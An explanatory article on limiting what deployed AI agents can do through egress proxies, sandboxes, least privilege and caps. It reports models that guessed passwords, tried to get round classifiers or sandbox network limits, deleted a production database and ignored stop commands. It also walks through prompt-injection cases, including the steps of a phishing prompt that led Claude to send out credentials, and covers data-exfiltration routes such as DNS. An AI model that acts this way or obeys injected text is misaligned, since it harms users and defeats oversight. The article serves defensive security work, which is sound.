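# Restricting network access and limiting the damage deployed AI agents can do

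## Why agents need limits enforced from outside the model

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a company's own software. While a chatbot produces text for a person to act on, an agent sends the email, edits the file or changes the database directly, usually through accounts that belong to the person or company it works for. Companies have quickly given agents more access. According to Anthropic's May 2026 engineering report, *How we contain Claude across products*, the company would have refused a year earlier to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, but now grants such access routinely.

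An agent's blast radius is the most harm it could do before something outside it stops it. Engineers can keep the blast radius small by limiting where the agent can send data, which files and accounts it can reach, how fast it can act and how much it can spend. Networks, operating systems, account permissions and billing systems enforce these limits, so the limits do not depend on what the model outputs.

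### One request, followed through an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces an ordinary request in which a user asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. A gateway first checks whether the user is allowed to instruct the agent. The runtime, which is the conventional program around the model, then combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes such as the user's location, and the request into one long text. The model returns a structured reply that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the weather service, a town and some dates. The runtime calls the tool, adds the forecast to the text and sends it all back to the model, which next names the spreadsheet tool. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

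The model only produces text. It can change things only through the runtime and the credentials the runtime uses, such as a key for the weather service and a login token for the account that holds the spreadsheet. If the token opens every document in the account, the agent can reach all of them, even though the task needs only one.

The task also needs a network connection, and the connection that sends the name of a town to the weather service could also send out the user's files. Traffic that leaves the environment where the agent runs is called egress, and moving data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Exfiltration also covers the theft of model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

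The forecast also enters the same running text as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined mix trusted and untrusted material this way. If someone has hidden a line in the weather page telling AI systems to send them the user's documents, the model may treat that line as part of its job. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

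A more careful set-up would run the tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach. All outbound requests would pass through an egress proxy, a server outside the agent's control, with an allowlist containing only the weather service and the spreadsheet's host. A default-deny rule would block all other traffic, including requests nobody had foreseen. A rate limit would restrict how many calls the agent could make in an hour. A hard spending cap would cut off paid services once the agent had spent a set amount, whereas an alert would only notify someone.

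### Misuse, error and attack

Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts. It can start with a user who, out of malice or carelessness, directs the agent to do damage. The careless cases are probably more familiar to most companies, such as a user telling the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command the user doesn't understand.

A model can also take harmful actions that nobody asked for, even if it isn't hostile. Weaker models tend to misread a situation and make obvious mistakes. More capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites measurements in which agents took benign but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic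 prompting.

Monitoring also finds rarer and more worrying behaviour. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which sets out the model's test results, Anthropic reports that the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored internal outputs. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service started guessing passwords. In another, a version tried to reach the web from inside a sandbox that did not allow it, and the sandbox blocked the request.

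Finally, the harm can start with an outside attacker, who uses prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around the model. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives the example of a coding assistant whose user asks it to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a sentence to the project's description telling any AI to download and run a certain program. The assistant reads the description, mistakes the sentence for an installation step and runs the program. Such attacks scale easily because a single poisoned page can affect every agent that reads it, and the attacker doesn't need to know who the victims are.

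Real cases can fall into more than one category. In an internal test at Anthropic, a colleague's phishing email persuaded an employee to paste in a prompt that led Claude to send out login credentials in 24 of 25 tries. The instruction came from an attacker, but Claude received it from a well-meaning user and followed it.

### Why one boundary can serve for all three

A control at the boundary can block a harmful action whatever caused it. Suppose the weather agent tries to send a file of passwords to an unfamiliar server. Its user may be stealing from an employer, the model may be making an off-site backup in an attempt to help, or the forecast page may have contained a hidden instruction. In each case, the egress proxy receives the same request and blocks it because the address is not on the allowlist. Anthropic similarly argues that credentials kept out of the sandbox cannot be extracted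 from it, whether the attempt comes from a user, the model or an attacker.

Rashidi argues that a perfectly aligned model can still carry out a dangerous action if the surrounding system allows it, and that an attacker who has fully hijacked a model gains nothing if the system refuses the action. A filter that looks for injected text offers weaker protection because it has to recognise what caused the action. In the phishing test, there was no injected text to find because the instruction came from the user.

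A boundary cannot prevent harm from the actions it permits. An agent with permission to edit a spreadsheet of temperatures can enter wrong values, and no firewall will detect the error. The protection therefore depends on how closely the agent's permissions match what its task requires.

### Making failure rarer and making it smaller

Anthropic describes the risk of a deployment as having two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Expected harm is roughly the product of the two, so a tenfold fall in the failure rate doesn't reduce it if the agent's reach makes each failure ten times as damaging. According to Anthropic, safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage has grown with capability and access.

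Training, written instructions, classifiers (smaller models that flag suspicious inputs or actions) and human approval make harm less likely. Sandboxes, egress controls, narrow permissions and caps limit how much harm an agent can do. Agents need these limits because preventive controls always miss some cases. Training makes bad outputs less likely but not impossible, and nobody can test a model on every text it might encounter. A classifier tuned to raise fewer false alarms will miss more dangers. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or blocks the coding agent's commands in place of the user, stops only about 0.4% of harmless commands but lets through about 17% of overeager actions. People who approve actions by hand also miss dangerous ones, partly because they tire of the prompts.

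Prompt injection has the best measurements. The figures below show how often an attacker succeeds with one attempt and with several, in tests that the security firm Gray Swan built or helped build. The oldest row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic's own reports.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
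|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | about 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Indirect Prompt Injection | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Anthropic |

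Not all of the rows are comparable. Anthropic retired the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models scored so close to perfect that the test no longer separated them. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks, chosen because they had worked across several models. Anthropic also ran its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

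An attack that rarely works on a single attempt becomes more likely to succeed at least once as the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This formula gives about 9.5% for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts and about 38% for GPT 5.6 Sol after 15. The measured figures are lower, at 5–6% and 20%, presumably because the model fails repeatedly in some situations and hardly ever in others. The lower figures are less reassuring than they seem, because an attacker who finds one of the weak situations can keep using it. In a separate test on coding tasks, an attacking program that improves through practice succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning. Those successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, each of which the attacker tried 200 times.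 Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results cut this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios.

No prompt injection attack succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, when Anthropic switched on both its inspection of incoming text and its classifier for outgoing actions. Without those safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios, compared with 81 for Opus 4.8. But zero out of 129 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of around 2% of such scenarios, and attackers will look for situations that the test left out. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

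Progress has also been uneven. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, but it was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste in themselves, as happened in the phishing test.

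Attacks may well succeed less often in practice than in these tests, because real attackers usually cannot rehearse against the exact system they are targeting, and repeated attempts raise the chance that someone notices. Even a low success rate could mean many successful attacks on a widely used agent if it reads enough hostile texts. These rates also cover only one of the three sources of harm.

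Controls that limit what an agent can do also fail, because the software that enforces them has bugs. Rashidi confirmed four disclosed vulnerabilities, all since patched, in coding agents and the software that isolates them. Two were in Claude Code. Once engineers find and fix such a bug, the same request fails every time, whereas a safeguard with a miss rate can fail again on each new attempt.

### Older than AI

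In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how a customer who gives private data to a service program can be sure that the program doesn't pass any of it to anyone else. Lampson showed that the program could leak the data by writing it to a file, hiding it in the customer's bill, or varying how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read the pattern. An agent with a network connection raises the same problem and has many more ways to leak data.

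Two years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out design principles for protecting information in computers. The best known is least privilege, which gives each program or person only the access its task requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, which is also the argument for keeping an agent's blast radius small. Allowlists and default-deny rules come from another of their principles, that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The alternative, listing what is forbidden, works poorly with agents. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from public code, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

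Zero trust came later, as companies found that strong perimeter defences did little once an intruder was inside. The analyst John Kindervag popularised the term around 2010. A zero-trust system checks each request on its own merits rather than trusting it because it comes from inside the network. Zero trust goes together with segmentation, which divides systems and data so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Both suit agents well, since an agent typically sits inside the company's network with valid credentials, where perimeter defences do nothing to restrain it.

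Pirch and colleagues extend this tradition to agents by treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as someone whom others may deceive and whose every action needs checking. They think making models themselves resistant to manipulation will be infeasible for the foreseeable future. They studied four general-purpose assistants that people run on their own machines, which are less tightly controlled than the coding agents companies manage centrally. Most fell well short of the standard of checking every action. In many such systems, the model, tools and file access all have the same level of trust, and some security rules exist only as instructions to the model. Of the four, only NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a sandbox, fully filtered network traffic. IronClaw partly filtered it, and OpenClaw and Nanobot did not filter it at all.

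## Estimating the worst case before deployment

A company can estimate an agent's blast radius before deploying it, because by then it knows which permissions the agent will have and who will monitor it. The estimate mostly involves making an inventory, followed by some multiplication.

A hypothetical online shop wants an agent to answer customer-support messages. The agent will look up customers in a database of 200,000 records, issue refunds, correct delivery addresses and send replies.

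### Listing what the agent can reach

The shop lists every credential, tool, data store and destination the agent can reach. For each entry, it asks what the worst use would be, how fast it could happen and who would notice.

| Within reach | Worst use | Speed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Copying records for an outsider | 50 records a minute | An engineer who reads the access log every four hours |
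| Refunds | Paying out on orders that had no problem | Ten refunds of $100 a minute | Finance staff, from a report every four hours |
| Delivery addresses | Overwriting correct addresses | 30 a minute | Customers, days later, when parcels don't arrive |
| Outgoing messages | Carrying the copied records out | As fast as the mail server allows | Possibly nobody |

The list has to cover everything the agent could use, which is usually more than the tools its instructions mention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also includes file permissions, network routes, delegated tokens and any service that will act on the agent's behalf. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. A coding agent doing a routine task in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in about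 nine seconds. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing domain names, and a list that described the token by that purpose would have missed that it could also delete live data.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests starting with the agent's credentials and asking what someone could access by stealing each one. It defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. If an employee must approve every refund, a shop's agent can't complete any on its own. But once an agent has read a sensitive record, checking its outgoing message can't undo the read, and the data may leave by another route.

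### Which harms recur

Published counts suggest that worst-case estimates should consider accidents at least as carefully as theft. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press and online discussions of production failures. They sorted the reports with a Claude model and reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases relevant to companies, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. Their breakdown by kind of harm follows.

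| Kind of harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Disruption of services or physical operations | 30 |
| Silent corruption of records or results | 23 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They published the count for Cyera, which sells data-security products and so gains if customers worry about agents. The ranking also partly reflects which incidents become public. Companies can hide a leaked password from customers more easily than a deleted database, because they can quietly replace the password. Halamish and Tokarev think that exposure and access failures are heavily underreported.

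Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method for *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates into 487 records, each with a supporting quotation that a second reviewer checked. A generative AI agent took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those involved real harm to someone. Most of the others were vulnerabilities that researchers had reported or demonstrated. Across the whole registry, which also includes some robots and vehicles, accidents account for nearly as many harmful records as attacks do, with real harm in 87 of the 92 failures with no adversary and 92 of the 110 attacks seen in the wild. They warn that their counts depend on who publishes and cannot give a failure rate. They also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

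### A bound on the loss

The inventory supplies the numbers for a simple bound:

Loss ≤ h × min(S, r × T)

Here S is the total stock at risk, r is the fastest rate at which the agent can do harm, T is the time from the first harmful action until something stops the agent, and h is the harm per unit. The number of units harmed can't exceed S, the number that exist, or rT, the most the agent can reach before it is stopped.

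Suppose the shop's agent starts copying records and nobody notices for four hours. At 50 records a minute, it exposes 12,000 records. Copying all 200,000 would take about 67 hours, so the copying rate and the time to detection determine how many are exposed. If the shop puts the harm at $10 a record, the loss is $120,000. That figure is rough because some costs, such as an investigation, arise as soon as one record is exposed.

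Refunds are easier to value because each dollar paid out counts as a dollar lost. An agent that issues ten $100 refunds a minute would pay out $240,000 in four hours, provided the account holds that much.

For changes to systems, the unit might be a file, a database entry or an hour of downtime. Suppose an agent can overwrite 30 delivery addresses a minute. It could overwrite 7,200 in four hours, but if only 5,000 orders are awaiting dispatch, it can affect at most 5,000. At $15 to correct each order, the loss is at most $75,000. Faster detection would reduce that loss only if someone noticed within the first 167 minutes, before the agent had overwritten all 5,000 addresses, and customers won't notice for days.

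The estimate should use the fastest rate that the connected systems accept, since a faulty agent may not keep to its usual pace. In one of Halamish and Tokarev's cases, a coding agent stuck in a loop spent $4,200 in three hours. At that rate, it would spend $84,000 over a 60-hour weekend.

T includes the time a stop command takes to work. Wang and colleagues found that in 60 of 695 incidents from two public repositories, people could see a failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it. In 54 of those 60, the agent was highly autonomous. In another case, an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but it did not obey them. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had deleted more than 200 emails. Even a working stop command can arrive too late. *Airlock* (2026) reports that commands to the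 busiest part of a multi-agent system took up to 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile, in a smart-home test where harmful actions began seconds after the alert. A company should therefore time a real shutdown, and Dehghantanha proposes time-to-contain as a standard measure for this.

Caps reduce the loss even if nobody notices the problem. With daily caps of 500 records and $2,000, the shop's agent would reach its record limit after ten minutes and its refund limit after two. The four-hour loss would fall from 12,000 records and $240,000 to 500 records and $2,000, or twice that if the caps reset partway through. Over a weekend, from 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday, an uncapped agent could copy 189,000 records and pay out $3.78 million. A capped agent could copy at most 2,000 records and pay out $8,000, because the period spans four calendar days. Actual losses can exceed the caps, since some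 rate limiters allow short bursts and some spending caps take effect late.

### Where the bound fails

Multiplying a rate by a time works only if harm builds up gradually. The PocketOS agent deleted all the data in one call, including the backups that the same token could reach. According to Halamish and Tokarev, recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere. Harm from reading data can be just as sudden. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left. If the shop's database has a bulk-export command, a limit of 50 requests a minute is a poor guide to how many records the agent can take. The shop should either remove such commands or assume that a single use will delete or expose everything they can reach.

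If a thief copies the agent's access token, switching off the agent doesn't stop the thief, so T lasts until the token expires or someone revokes it. If the shop's token lasts 90 days, a thief working at the agent's pace could take all 200,000 records in under three days. The thief could go faster if only the agent's own software enforces that pace. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials and checks that revoking access also stops tokens already issued.

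An agent may also be able to reach more than the inventory shows, because access to one system can lead to another. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two proprietary agent products in 2025. One product fixed bugs in a code repository, and from its container, a kind of sandbox, the testers could reach internal storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The other product's container had no restriction on outbound traffic and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. The worst case for either product therefore included data unrelated to the agent's task. A company can look for such routes by testing what the agent can reach from inside its environment, instead of relying on the design documents.

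Finally, many copies of an agent can fail together because they share a model, instructions and often the same sources of text. Twenty copies of the support agent could read 1,000 records a minute and get through the whole database in 200 minutes, within the four hours. Their refunds could reach $4.8 million. If each copy has its own caps, the combined daily limits become 10,000 records and $40,000, so the copies need to share one set of caps. Faults can also spread between agents. *Airlock* describes how an agent's faulty entry in a shared workspace or memory can influence other agents that read it, even if they have separate permissions.

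*Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes the shared limit for agents that delegate work. Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the blast radius, and each agent gets a budget. An agent can use a resource only if its permissions allow it and the resource's score fits within the remaining budget, which the system updates before each action. Because a sub-agent receives no more scope or budget than its parent has, its maximum blast radius cannot exceed the parent's. The proof covers a single chain of delegation, so sub-agents working in parallel would still need to share one budget. The guarantee also depends on the scores being accurate.

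### Three capabilities that should not meet

The bound is the same for attacks and accidents, but the inventory can also reveal a combination of permissions that makes data theft especially easy. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A single prompt injection is then enough to steal the data. One tool may provide all three, as in Willison's example of a connector for the code-hosting service GitHub that could read public comments, open private repositories and publish changes.

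Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, such as human approval. The name comes from a Chromium browser project rule that forbids combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

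Meta's version covers more than data theft, because an injected instruction can also make an agent delete files or send money. Willison welcomed this broader scope in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

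The rule doesn't protect against mistakes or excessive privileges, as Meta acknowledges. An agent that reads only trusted material can satisfy the rule and still delete a production database. A limit on each session also doesn't deal with instructions that persist after the session ends. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that an injected instruction can be stored in an agent's memory and take effect every time the memory loads, or pass to another agent through the first agent's output. McKerchar also argues that the most useful agents tend to need all three properties, which makes the rule hard to follow in practice.

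### Choosing which one to remove

The best property to remove is usually the one the task needs least, provided software outside the model can enforce the restriction. For research on the public web, that is access to private data. Meta suggests running the browser in a sandbox with no logged-in accounts, which leaves an attacker little to steal. A travel assistant needs both web pages and personal details, so Meta restricts its actions instead. A person confirms each booking, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has constructed itself.

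Untrusted content is probably the hardest to remove reliably. For an internal coding agent, Meta proposes filtering material by who wrote it, but a trusted author can unknowingly pass on an attacker's text, as the employee did in Anthropic's phishing test. Closing the outside channel has a better record. Willison found that vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route data could leave by, though it is difficult to find every route because even loading an image can send information out.

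An agent can also have the properties at different times. In Meta's example, the agent starts with web access and no private data, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems with communication disabled. The switch has to be one-way because an instruction from the web may still be in the agent's context.

The shop can't remove untrusted content, since reading customers' messages is the agent's job, but it can narrow the other two properties. The database can release only the logged-in customer's record, and replies can go only to that customer's chat. Refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, with an employee approving large ones. A malicious message could then expose only the sender's own record, instead of all 200,000. A persuasive customer might still talk the agent into a refund they don't deserve, so the shop would keep the $2,000 daily cap.

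## Blocking outbound traffic by default

To close an agent's outside channel, a company starts with a default-deny rule, which is standard in network security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the rule in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Control SC-7(5) requires an organization to deny inbound and outbound network traffic by default and allow it by exception.

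An organization can apply SC-7(5) at the edge of its network, to particular systems, or both. Applying it only at the edge is too coarse for agents. Employees' browsers need to reach almost any website, so an office firewall usually permits nearly all outbound web traffic, including traffic from an agent on an employee's laptop. A coding agent may need only five destinations, so the company can restrict it much more tightly than the employee, provided something separates the agent's traffic from the employee's.

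### One request, from name to log entry

Suppose a coding agent installs a Python package. The installer, pip, has to contact pypi.org, the public registry of Python packages.

Computers connect to numerical addresses, so pip first looks up the address of pypi.org on a name server, using the domain name system (DNS). The name server can record the name and which machine looked it up, but not what the program does with the address. A program that already has an address can skip the lookup.

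Next, pip opens a connection to that address, normally on port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic. A firewall along the route can read the address and port and measure the amount of data. It can't determine the site's name from the address, and a large hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated sites from one address.

Before sending its request, pip sets up an encrypted connection to the server using TLS, the protocol behind "https". The opening message usually includes the server's name unencrypted. After that, anyone along the route is unable to read what is sent, including the page requested, any credentials, and whether the program is downloading or uploading a file.

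With an egress proxy, a program gives the proxy the name of the host it wants to reach, and the proxy decides whether to connect. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's proxy checks the name against the allowlist and looks up the address only if the name passes. It doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the name the program supplied. Anthropic warns that a program could misstate its destination, and recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic where that risk matters.

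A decrypting proxy presents its own certificate to the program, reads the request, then encrypts it again for the real server. It can distinguish a GET request, which fetches something, from a POST request, which submits something, and it can check which part of a site the request is for. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes this arrangement in OpenShell, the company's open-source sandbox for agents. OpenShell checks individual requests to web services that have such rules, and passes other permitted connections through without inspecting their contents. However, some programs reject the substitute certificate, and an intruder who takes over the proxy can read everything that passes through it.

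Finally, the proxy writes a log entry. For a refused connection, OpenShell records the host, the port, the program and the reason for the refusal, but not why the agent tried to connect. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes combining the proxy logs for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with logs of the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and any approvals. An AI system then reviews the combined logs to help the security team distinguish expected actions from mistakes or attacks.

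### Addresses, names and cloud credentials

Rules based on IP addresses break when those addresses change. Cloud services spread their traffic over many machines and change addresses without notice. An outdated rule may then block the service or allow traffic to whoever has taken over its old address. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, with a separate allowlist for each type of agent. Changing addresses were one of the main difficulties in applying the allowlists, because someone had to keep updating the rules.

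Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, therefore recommends rules based on names for agents that run on Kubernetes, the widely used system for managing containers. The network software watches the answers to name lookups and opens the matching addresses. Support varies between cloud providers:

- **Google's service** supports such rules but limits each name to 50 addresses.
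- **Microsoft's service** offers them as a paid add-on, which may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests a second for each pod, Kubernetes' basic unit of one or more containers.
- **Amazon's standard network policies** don't support them, according to Podala Narasimha, so customers need other network software or an egress proxy.

Name lookups need their own rule because they are also outbound traffic. Name servers forward each lookup until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, and an attacker may run that server. A program can hide data in the name it looks up, and the data reaches the attacker even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets an agent reach only the cluster's name server, an internal gateway and one model service, but it leaves this route open by allowing lookups of any name. A company can close it by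 answering lookups only for names on the allowlist or, as Claude Code's sandbox does, by letting only the proxy perform them.

Whoever controls a permitted domain can also point its name at an address inside the company's network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex proxy refuses names that resolve to private addresses and names it can't look up. OpenAI cautions that this only reduces the risk, since the address could change between the check and the connection. Claude Code refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to certain special local addresses. It lets permitted names connect to the company's private network, which makes internal services easier to reach but gives less protection.

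One of those special addresses is worth blocking explicitly. On machines rented from the large cloud providers, programs can usually ask a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 for temporary credentials to the company's cloud account. The request doesn't pass through the company's outer firewall, so rules there can't stop it. Claude Code's check blocks a name that resolves to this address, but if a program uses the number directly, whether the request is allowed depends on the ordinary allowlist or the user. Maiti's design permits the metadata service only for agents that audit the security of the others. Most agents can work without it.

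### Choosing where to enforce the rule

The simplest boundary is no network access at all. An agent can still work this way because its runtime, outside the sandbox, can call the model while the commands that the model requests run offline. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup script installs the project's dependencies with internet access, and then the agent starts work with the network off by default. Before the agent starts, Codex also removes any secrets that the setup needed. This approach works well when everything a task needs is known in advance, but badly if the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package.

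An operating-system sandbox uses the operating system's built-in features to restrict a program and everything it starts. On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network environment with no connection to the real one. On macOS, the system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Such sandboxes start quickly and work on a developer's laptop, but they restrict only what runs inside them. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but not its web-fetching tool or the local programs that connect it to other services. The web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, not the sandbox's domain list.

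A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than an ordinary container does because it has its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, and a flaw in it can let a program escape. But a virtual machine with an open internet connection can send data out as easily as a laptop can, so it still needs a rule restricting outbound traffic. Anthropic designed its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, so that two of the main protections sit outside the virtual machine's kernel and would remain in place even if the agent gained full control inside. The virtual machine's isolation also prevents the customer's security software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

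For agents on a company's servers, a container network policy lets a central team set rules for all traffic from a container, whichever program sends it. In Kubernetes, the policy does nothing unless the cluster's network software enforces it. Standard policies filter only by address and port, so they can't allow an agent to read from a service while blocking uploads to it.

An egress proxy can make that distinction if it decrypts traffic, but it needs one of the other boundaries to force traffic through it. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from Ethane, an earlier design for controlling company networks from one place, whose designers argued that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it. A sandbox, virtual machine or container policy should therefore remove every route out except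 the one through the proxy.

Some deployments skip that step and only tell programs to use the proxy, through settings such as the HTTPS_PROXY variable. The setting can't enforce this, because programs can ignore the variable and an agent with a shell can change it, perhaps just to fix a download that keeps failing. If a direct route exists, the traffic then bypasses the proxy and doesn't appear in its log. Claude Code uses the same variables, but a program that ignores them can't connect. Plain SSH, a common tool for logging in to other machines, fails inside the sandbox even when its destination is on the allowlist, as do most database drivers.

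The agent must not be able to edit the allowlist. Claude Code prevents sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access. Tran and colleagues write that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing restrictions on itself.

### The February 2026 test

With no block on outbound traffic, Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs of Anthropic's phishing test, a controlled exercise that a researcher carried out in February 2026. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run something, and the prompt that came with it read like routine setup instructions. The steps included reading the file where Amazon's cloud tools store login credentials, encoding the contents and sending them to an outside address.

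All 25 runs used the same prompt, which came from one successful phishing email. The result is strong evidence about how Claude handled that prompt, but it doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails or how Claude would handle a differently worded request.

The other safeguards had little basis for blocking the actions, because Anthropic's classifiers assess actions largely by what the user wants, and the user had asked for exactly them. According to Anthropic, a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. Asking for approval might not have helped either, because the person approving had already been deceived. Even without deception, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's usage data.

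Training could presumably make a model less likely to send credentials to unfamiliar addresses. But ordinary deployment scripts also read credentials and contact outside servers, so a model that refused every such request would be much less useful, and one that judged each case would sometimes be wrong. An egress proxy would have blocked the unlisted address in all 25 runs, and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would also have prevented the theft.

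Turning on Claude Code's sandbox alone might not have been enough. With its default settings, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files. When a command tries to reach a new host, Claude Code usually asks the user for permission, and in this case the user was the person the email had fooled. A strict allowlist blocks the connection without asking.

After the test, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat system. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so they added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

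### Building an allowlist

A company rarely knows in advance every destination an agent needs. It can find out by running typical tasks in log-only mode, in which the proxy records each connection but blocks nothing. Because this mode offers no protection, the company should use it only in a test environment with dummy credentials and no private data. The test should also include rare tasks, such as preparing a release, or the finished allowlist will block them later.

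In its OpenShell documentation, NVIDIA recommends skipping the log-only phase. It argues that a company can deny every connection from the start, read the log of refusals and allow what the agent needs while the sandbox keeps running. This is safer when the agent already handles real data, but probably slower, because a program often stops at its first refused connection and the next one appears only after someone has fixed the first. A company can combine the advantages of both approaches by doing a log-only run in a test environment and then using NVIDIA's method in production.

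The log records what the agent did, which may differ from what it needed, so someone has to match each destination to a task. The table shows an example for a hypothetical coding agent that works on a Python project and needs a model service, a code host and a package registry.

| Destination | Program | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | The agent's runtime | Calling the model | Allow |
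| github.com | git | Fetching and submitting code | Allow |
| api.github.com | gh, GitHub's command-line tool | Reading and filing issues | Allow reading; allow new issues in one project |
| pypi.org | pip | Finding packages | Allow |
| files.pythonhosted.org | pip | Downloading packages | Allow |
| A documentation site | curl, a download tool | One migration task | Allow for two weeks |
| A usage-statistics server | A testing tool | None | Deny |
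| 169.254.169.254 | A cloud library | None | Deny |

Someone writing the list from memory would probably have missed files.pythonhosted.org. Python's registry uses separate hosts for its index and its files, so an agent allowed to reach only pypi.org could find packages but not download them. The metadata service appears in the log, possibly because the cloud library looks for credentials whenever it starts, even though this project doesn't use any.

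OpenShell can restrict which programs connect as well as where they connect. It permits a connection only if the program and destination appear in the same block of the policy, so a downloaded script that runs curl can't use the permission meant for git. NVIDIA notes that OpenShell also blocks calls to outside model services unless the policy lists them or the company routes them through OpenShell's own address for model traffic.

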